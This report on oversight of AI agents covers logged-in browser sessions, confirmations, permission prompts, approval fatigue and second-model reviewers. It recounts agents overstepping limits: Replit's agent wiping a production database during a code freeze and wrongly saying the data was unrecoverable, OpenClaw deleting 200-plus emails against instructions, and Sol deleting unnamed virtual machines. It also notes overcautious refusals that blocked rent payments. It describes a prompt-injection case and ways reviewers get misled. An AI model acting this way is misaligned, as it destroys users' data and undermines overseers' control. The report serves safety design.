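A user who types a password, or approves its use, lets an agent into an account but hasn't approved what the agent does there afterward. The website treats every click in the session as the account holder's own, so any further limit has to come from the agent's developer or the user.

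Somebody who signs an agent in to a hotel site to book a room has surely agreed to the ordinary steps of booking, such as opening the calendar and entering a name, but not necessarily to everything the login allows. The session also outlasts the task. If the user asks the same agent to compare prices next month, it will still have access to their saved details and existing reservations, although comparing prices requires neither.

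By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website in OpenAI's cloud browser. Signing in is a separate step, and OpenAI tells users that they still need to review important actions on sites they have allowed. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot that looks for useful updates unprompted can read connected sources but can't control a browser. It can therefore use an open session only for work that somebody has assigned, including scheduled work.

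The distinction matters mainly because of prompt injection. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent gives the example of a user who lets the agent consult their calendar and email to find a restaurant for a group dinner. The agent comes across a malicious comment on a web page, instructing it to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to an attacker. The attack doesn't require the agent to know the user's password, because access to the inbox is enough to reset it.

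Keeping the password from the model therefore protects the password better than the account. OpenAI protects the account in other ways, including training, monitoring and confirmations, but these reduce the risk without removing it. In January 2025 the company tested Operator on 31 injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The final model was susceptible in 23% of them, compared with 62% without any defences. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it. Those figures describe an early model, but in December 2026 OpenAI was still warning dot users that its protections "do not eliminate" the risk.

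A user can end the agent's access by clearing the cloud browser's cookies, for one site or all of them. Clearing the cookies on their own laptop has no effect, because the session is stored in the remote browser. This can also be convenient. After MacStories' reviewer signed in to sites on the iPhone, those sites were also available to the agent from the Mac.

### Taking control without the context

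People who take over from a machine have usually been doing something else. They may not know what the machine has done so far, and they can resume control long before they understand the situation.

Researchers have studied handovers of control in partly automated cars, which drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues had drivers use a tablet, then asked them to take over 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with 5 seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers resumed control on a simulated motorway when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and tended to take longer if they had been reading.

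Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after they took back control from an automated car. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that people took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they had been using a handheld device.

Most of these times have no counterpart in a browser. A user can usually leave a login page open for much longer than a minute, and the delay puts nobody in danger. Some steps do have time limits, such as entering a security code before it expires or booking a hotel room held for only ten minutes, but even these allow far more time than a driver has when approaching an obstacle.

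Like drivers, users can have control before they understand the situation, and extra time helps only if they can find out what they missed. That may be harder in a browser than in a car. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters for the next few seconds, but a user who takes over at a login page can't tell from that page whether the agent followed a link in a suspicious email to get there, or whether it entered the wrong dates three pages earlier. OpenAI's sign-in form addresses part of the problem by showing the site's address and adding a phishing check. The driving studies measured reaction times and the quality of driving, so they give no estimate of how often people would notice a fake login page or a wrong date.

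An agent can lose context when the user takes control. ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled its browser, so it had to work out from the resulting page what had changed. OpenAI warned that the agent sometimes couldn't pick up where it had left off, and might have to set up the run again or ask the user to take over a second time.

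## Asking before a consequential action

An agent has filled a shopping basket, and its user sees the question "Place this order for $140?" The question could be a confirmation from the model or a permission prompt from the software. The two can look identical on screen, and the difference matters only when something goes wrong. Instead of asking, the agent could also decline to buy anything.

### Confirmation, permission prompt and refusal

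A confirmation depends on the model recognizing that the next step is consequential and producing a question instead of a tool call. The model can take context into account, so it might ask before emailing a client but not before sending the user a copy of their own notes. If it fails to ask, the tool call goes ahead unless something else stops it.

A permission prompt appears only when a rule in the harness triggers it, so the user isn't asked about actions the rule doesn't cover. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asks before it runs commands or modifies files, but many users add broad rules that always allow certain kinds of command. Some of these rules let the agent run any script it writes, so the commands that could do the most damage no longer trigger a prompt.

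Scripts complicate approval even without such rules, because one script can perform many actions. In its current developer guide, OpenAI therefore recommends putting permission checks inside the functions that a script has to call. It adds that instructions to the model "complement these controls but do not replace them".

When a model refuses a task, the user has nothing to approve, and legitimate work can be blocked. Operator's refusal of banking transactions, for example, also stopped people who only wanted to pay their rent. Refusal is trained behaviour, as confirmation is, so it can also fail to happen. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent refused 97.0% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89.0% of high-stakes ones such as account transfers. Two versions of Operator had refused 92% and 98% of the high-stakes tasks. Users at least know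 when a payment is blocked, but if the agent failed to ask before buying something, they may not find out until it is delivered.

Software can also mishandle a question from the model or the platform. OpenAI's interface for computer-operating models can attach safety checks to a proposed action, and the developer's program must acknowledge them. In the forum post *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a developer describes getting stuck because an early model reported that it was confirming an action with the user, but the list of checks was empty. The program was built to answer only those checks, not a confirmation request from the model itself.

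Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* provides starter code that automatically acknowledges every safety check unless the developer changes a setting. The check still takes place, but no person sees it. By contrast, one of OpenAI's own current samples stops when it receives a check. OpenAI tells developers to add human approval only if their application can handle it.

### How often models ask

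OpenAI measures how often its models ask for confirmation when they should, which it calls confirmation recall. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% overall, close to the 90.8% and 92.1% of the two Operator versions. OpenAI regards the 91.0% as an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. For critical actions, recall was 100.0% for both payments and changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

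Results were much the same a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, covers three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. They scored between 98% and 100% for financial transactions, 98% or 99% for high-stakes communication, and 93% or 94% for general confirmations. Their predecessor, GPT-5.5, had scored 100%, 98% and 94%.

OpenAI trained these models to follow both its own policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy, which consists of written instructions on when to ask. Developers can adapt the confirmation policy to their products, and OpenAI can revise its instructions quickly if it discovers a problem.

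Recall doesn't penalize needless questions, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%. Recall also depends heavily on the test cases. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI published a test that counts harmful outcomes instead of questions. The models worked in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management applications. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, resources that were easy to confuse and complex permissions, but every task had a safe solution. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default.

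| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data leaked | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A written policy alone cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. Astra did slightly better without the policy than Sol did with it, and the policy helped Astra less. It didn't reduce data leaks. Astra's training probably already covers much of what the policy requires, so the policy adds less.

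Sol's results also show that a high recall score guarantees little. In July it asked before 98% of financial transactions, yet in the September test it still made unauthorized ones in 7.4% of runs with the policy in place. The two figures don't conflict, because the September tasks were adversarial and neither rate describes ordinary use. But a model is most likely to skip the question when it has misunderstood the situation, which is when the user most needs to be asked. For payments, a check outside the model, such as the biometric approval in ChatGPT Wallet, can still stop a purchase that the model should have asked about.

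Developers also have a reason to make agents less cautious, since cautious agents get less done. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra instructions not to overwrite users' work. To improve autonomy, it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting work without those instructions. In a test where OpenAI planted user changes and data in the agent's way, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving them intact, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both scored 0.44 for leaving them intact and also completing the task correctly. In separate tests of coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

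### Which actions call for a question

An action is a good candidate for a question if it has at least one of these properties:

- It is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.
- Other people will see it, such as a message sent in the user's name.
- It is costly, such as a purchase or a subscription.
- It involves sensitive information, such as a medical record or a home address.

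OpenAI's current guide for developers sorts actions into three levels. At the strictest level, the user has to take over, for example to complete a password change or get past a browser's security warning. At the second, the agent must ask immediately before every action, such as deleting data, changing sharing settings, installing newly downloaded software, sending messages or completing payments. At the third, the user's original request can be enough if it explicitly allows the action, such as logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading a file or sharing specific sensitive data that the user has already approved.

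These categories are only a rough guide to the harm an action can do. Uploading a file is at the third level, but a confidential contract uploaded to a public site may be as hard to get back as one emailed to a stranger. Deleting data is at the second level, even if the agent created the file a minute ago and nobody needs it. A software rule will either produce such mismatches or have to be very detailed. A model can judge the particular case if it understands the case correctly.

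OpenAI also advises developers to let the agent finish the safe work first and ask just before the risky step. At checkout, for example, the agent can show the user the actual total instead of only a plan. The agent should ask before typing sensitive data into a form, though, because OpenAI counts typing it as sending it. Permission also has to come from the user, so the agent should treat any claim in a web page or an email that the user has approved something as untrusted content and possibly as a prompt injection.

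### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A simple rule for deciding uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the person notices, if it is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if the wrong action goes ahead.
- *c* is the cost of interrupting the person.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it does ask, the person catches a share *d* of the wrong actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but the interruption costs *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

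*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent is about to make a $500 non-refundable booking that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and asking the user to approve it takes $1 worth of their time. If the user would notice 90% of mistakes, asking saves $4.50 on average and is worth the interruption. If they would notice only 10%, asking saves $0.50, which is less than the $1 it costs. Asking breaks even when the user would notice 20% of mistakes.

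Under this rule, asking is worth much less when an action can be undone. If the user could cancel the same booking for $20, even a perfect reviewer would save only 20 cents per question. A detailed request can also reduce the need to ask, because someone who has named the hotel, the dates and the price has left the agent less to get wrong.

The wording of the question affects *d*. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues had eight people supervise commercial agents and found that the most common error was a mismatch between what an agent reported doing and what it did. In one case the activity list said the agent had chosen 4 July as a start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who approved "Book from 4 July" would have been approving a booking from 9 July, however carefully they read the question. A confirmation that shows the live booking page, or details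 taken directly from it, gives the user a better chance of noticing the error. Frequent questions may also lower *d*, because people can stop reading them.

In practice, *p* is the hardest quantity to estimate. If the model estimates its own chance of error, it will be least likely to ask when it is confidently wrong. A permission prompt avoids this problem by relying on the type of action, but it produces many unnecessary questions. *L* has to include other people's losses too. Otherwise, an agent could reasonably skip a question that costs its user a dollar and saves a colleague a day's work. A company may also prefer to ask about a very unlikely disaster even when the average saving is below *c*, because it could not survive the disaster.

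The rule also treats each action separately, but an agent's mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. Horvitz used expected utility to decide when software should offer a service, but Zhou and colleagues argue that such models don't extend to long tasks. Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimize the expected time to finish a task correctly. Every check takes time, but a late check leaves the person with more steps to search through for the first error and the agent with more steps to redo.

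In one study, 48 people supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each participant tried both a model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. With the checkpoints, tasks took 13.54% less time on average, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

This is good evidence that a long task should have more than one check. It has less bearing on whether to ask before sending an email, because the experiment's errors could all be repaired, with only time lost. The model also assumes that a person who checks a step always judges it correctly, which amounts to setting *d* at 1. In the earlier study, the eight participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of those trials involved hotel bookings, and it was debatable whether choosing a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links was a mistake.

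### What a "yes" covers

A person can answer a question carefully and still permit more than they meant to, or less than the agent then does. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, which can be on one programmer's computer or on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

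The user had asked the agent to delete some branches, but may have meant only the ones on their own computer, and had not said what counted as old. The agent decided both points itself, using a text pattern the user had never seen to determine which branches were old. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else.

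In its automated checks on Claude Code's actions, Anthropic treats a user's request as authorizing only what it specifies. Anything the agent chooses for itself remains unauthorized until the user agrees. Anthropic also warns against "approval-shaped evidence", meaning words that resemble permission but don't cover the action in question. For example, a user who approves one deletion has not approved every similar deletion later.

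Agents would be tiresome if they applied this reading to everything. People say "clean up" because they don't want to make the list themselves, and an agent that asked about each branch would hand that work back to them. The sensible compromise is for the agent to fill in details itself when a mistake is easy to undo, and to show those details when it isn't. For the branches, it could do all the searching and then ask, "Delete these 14 branches from the shared server? Three contain other people's work." A yes would then cover 14 named branches, whereas a yes to "Shall I go ahead with the cleanup?" would add almost nothing to the original request. OpenAI's guide similarly allows one confirmation to cover several risky actions if they are imminent and well defined, but not if later steps are still unclear.

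Even specific approval can fail to protect a user if the agent then changes the target. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran a simulation on its internal traffic in which a user authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent, Sol, couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them. A permission prompt tied to the machines' names would have caught the substitution, but a prompt that approved "deleting virtual machines" would have allowed it.

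Some permissions are broad by design. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the current instructions for letting its coding agent Codex operate a computer, describes prompts for permission to use a particular app. If the user chooses "Always allow", the permission extends to future tasks. That may be fine for a calculator, but someone who chose it for their email app so that Codex could find an invoice might later be surprised by how much they had permitted.

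### Replit and OpenClaw

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, yet the agent deleted the application's live production database. According to SFist (2025), it had also disregarded directives to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". In screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent's output attributed the deletion to panic, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

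Lemkin's directive was a confirmation rule written in ordinary language, so it worked only if the model followed it. The software had no control that would hold changes to the live database until he approved them, or keep the agent out of that database altogether. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and announced the second kind of control, an automatic separation between the development and live databases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was also improving its tools for restoring earlier versions and developing a planning-only mode. That mode would have enforced Lemkin's freeze, because it would let users discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk.

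The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit had backups with a one-click restore and suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual instead of accepting the agent's answer. That is a fair criticism of how he responded to the loss, but the backups only limited the damage from an action he had tried to prevent.

The second incident involved Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, to manage her email. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected it to her much larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. Willison (2026) describes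 a screenshot showing one of its commands, which was meant to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to context compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software compresses the earlier parts. The compressed version of Yue's session had apparently lost her instruction to wait. This would also explain why weeks of success on the test inbox didn't predict the failure, since that inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction.

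Yue had asked the agent to confirm deletions with her, but no permission prompt enforced this. A rule in the harness that held every deletion for her approval would have survived compaction because it would not have been part of the conversation. She could also have avoided the need for confirmation by having the agent only suggest deletions, which requires permission to read the inbox but not to delete anything.

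## Habitual approval, and second models that approve instead

Requiring Summer Yue's approval for every deletion would have protected her inbox only if she had read the requests. Someone who has to answer 200 nearly identical questions may stop reading them long before the end. This loss of attention from approving many requests, most of them harmless, is called approval fatigue.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because they prompt users for permission so often. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% and announced that a second AI model would take over most approvals. OpenAI had released a similar feature for Codex in April.

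### What an approval rate can show

Neither percentage proves much, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Suppose Claude Code asks permission for 1,000 actions, and 30 of them are bad. A user who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, as does a user who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. The automated reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex approves around 99% of the requests it receives, which can't be due to boredom. The rise from 93% to 97% could also mean either that users became less attentive or that Claude proposed fewer actions worth refusing.

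Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to say no. However, plans are easier to object to because they are in ordinary language and cover decisions that users tend to make themselves. Rejecting a plan may also mean only that the user prefers another approach.

A permission prompt can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could have missed the danger. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for permission.

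For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle approval requests and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all much the same and "stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

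However, about three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely when an agent requested permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Someone who approves nearly everything by habit might therefore still catch a harmful deletion, but surveys can't establish whether they would.

Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped the approval prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since a user may approve the tenth request only because they are tired of answering.

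### An experiment with planted commands

Showing people something they ought to refuse directly tests whether they check. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic tested its automated check, auto mode, on the same commands.

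The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
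| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the automated check. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The gain is small because testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This decline is better evidence of fatigue than any approval rate. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

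Fatigue also can't explain most of the failure, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared.

The testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. People guarding their own work might do considerably better. The study also comes from the company that sells auto mode, which published it to justify a product change. The 89% should be read alongside a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

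The test also differed from ordinary work because the testers had no project of their own. A model can often recognize a clearly dangerous command from its text, but when a user says "clean up old branches", only that user knows whether they meant the ones on the shared server. The experiment left out this knowledge, which is the main advantage a real user has over an automated check.

People did much better in an independent experiment from August 2026. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

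Their task was easier because the requests described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions went too far, so participants had reason to stay alert and little time to tire. Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many real users would welcome. The 13.6% is therefore a poor general measure of human attention. The catch rate appears to depend heavily on how clear the requests are and how often they should be refused.

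### Harm in ordinary sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

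These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm happens in general or, strictly, which mode has more of it. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes' overall rates would be equal.

Users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have offered more opportunities to do serious damage. But auto mode lets an agent run for longer, which gives it more time to do something wrong and makes the lower figure more impressive. The grading model could also have misjudged what a user wanted. The comparison found a difference in the same direction as the experiment, which makes it less likely that the experiment's result came only from testers having nothing to lose, but it is too weak to show how large the difference is.

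### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first appeared in March 2026 for Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists it as the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Claude Code therefore no longer asks before most commands unless the user or their company has chosen another mode.

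On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week, so the change now also affects people who never write code.

An action goes through several stages:

1. The harness applies the permission rules that the user or company has set. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do those that a narrow rule allows. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any script.
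2. For actions with more potential for harm, a second model, called the classifier, decides before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so persuasive wording from the agent can't influence it.
3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again and reasons before giving a final answer.
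4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In Anthropic's original design, an agent running where no user could answer simply stopped.

The classifier has to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do.

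Users and companies can mark particular tools as "ask", and Claude Code won't approve those automatically in any mode. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even when the user asks for it. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This resembles the takeovers that OpenAI requires for password changes.

### How Auto-review decides

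Codex relies more on its sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands there, all without asking. It needs approval to go further, for example to use the network. Until April 2026, users could either answer approval requests themselves or give Codex full access, which removed the sandbox.

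Auto-review sends the requests to a second Codex agent instead. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. The reviewer sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. Besides the user's messages and the proposed action, it sees the agent's visible updates and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does.

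If the reviewer denies a request, it gives a reason, and Codex tells the working agent to find a substantially safer approach or stop and ask the user. The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report a snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

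With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. In this snapshot, the sandbox made 9,280 questions unnecessary before any model had to judge them, and the reviewer then dealt with all but three of the rest. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to make this the default. In May 2026, OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer, so people had to turn Auto-review on. Inside OpenAI, Auto-review already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app in April, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

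### Misses and false alarms

An automated check can let a dangerous action through or block a harmless one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier's quick first decision missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second decision cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a check that keeps stopping harmless work would drive users back to switching off all the checks.

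The 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. An attentive user is well placed to catch this kind of mistake, because users know best what they agreed to.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear, and found that 81.0% of the dangerous actions went through. They don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads were very different. Since that test, in April, Anthropic has given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

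| Reviewer | Test | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Planted dangerous commands | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | The same planted commands | 11.0% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of Claude going too far | 17% |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
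| People deciding on every action | Simulated day (Yan) | 40.4% |

Only the first two rows used the same commands, so the table can't be used to rank the two companies' products or to show that people are better or worse than models in general. It does show that miss rates depend heavily on the test. Auto mode's range from 5.7% to 81.0%, so any one of these figures means little without a description of its test.

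Both companies caution against relying too heavily on these checks. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it still recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's testers found cases in which others could mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intent.

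Anthropic's March post calls auto mode worse than manual review by a careful reviewer, and its August post calls it better than manual review by typical users. The choice of mode therefore depends partly on how carefully a user reviews, which users may find hard to judge for themselves. Nearly half of the practitioners in the survey considered themselves careful readers, while only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused the planted command. The two groups are different people and the testers had less at stake, but feeling careful is probably not enough evidence that a user is careful. Yan's participants reported high control whichever system they used, including the one that let the most overreach through.

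### What remains for the person

When a second model handles approvals, people still write the policy it applies, answer the few requests it passes to them, and review the finished work.

The policy defines what the model should trust and what it should block. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, so a company has to list any other storage and services it wants agents to use freely. The default policy also includes more than 20 blocking rules, which administrators can edit or add to. Codex lets companies and individuals change its reviewer's policy, and the company's version takes precedence.

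*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's customers handle this. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and its contents. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each tool call when he works on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic chose to publish these success stories, so they show what careful customers do rather than what is typical. Garner's manager also found that the classifier needed little tuning, so much of the policy in force there is Anthropic's own.

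Writing good rules is difficult for people without technical experience. A second group in Yan's experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. Then they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for the people who had set no rules. The four categories were broad, and more specific rules might have worked better.

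Escalations, the requests that the second model passes on to a person, should be easier to judge well. The second model filters out most of the safe requests, so each remaining request is more likely to involve a wrong action and be worth the interruption. A person with three requests to answer instead of 720 may also examine each one more carefully.

Yan's third group partly tests whether people are more careful when they have fewer actions to review. A model approved eight of the 18 actions for these 44 people and left the other ten to them, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among the people who decided on every action, so the shorter list did not make them noticeably more careful. But they still faced ten questions in 11 minutes, and the experiment doesn't show what people do with one question a day.

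Even an attentive person can't catch dangerous actions that the reviewer in Codex misses, because it escalates only actions it has already denied. Any misses are among the 713 actions that went ahead. The person can approve harmless actions that the reviewer denied by mistake, but can also approve dangerous ones that it was right to stop. Better answers to escalations would make the system more useful and prevent some bad approvals, but they wouldn't lower the reviewer's miss rate.

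Whoever reviews the results is therefore left to catch the missed errors, at least where the harm can still be undone. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready for him in the morning. Habit can affect this kind of review too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience, though better code may partly explain this.

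### Whether a human is still in the loop

The companies' wording suggests that automatic approval takes the person out of the loop for individual actions. In the title of its post, OpenAI describes Auto-review as working "without synchronous human oversight", meaning no one has to be present while the agent acts. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, says reviewing every command "keeps a human in the loop" but becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours. With auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions.

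A defender of the phrase could reply that people still set the task, write the rules, answer escalations and can stop the agent at any time, while the second model only sorts requests, much as an executive's secretary sorts the post. The defender could add that very little is lost when a model takes over approvals. Anthropic's testers were in the loop in the strictest sense, since every command waited for them, and they still approved about six out of seven dangerous ones.

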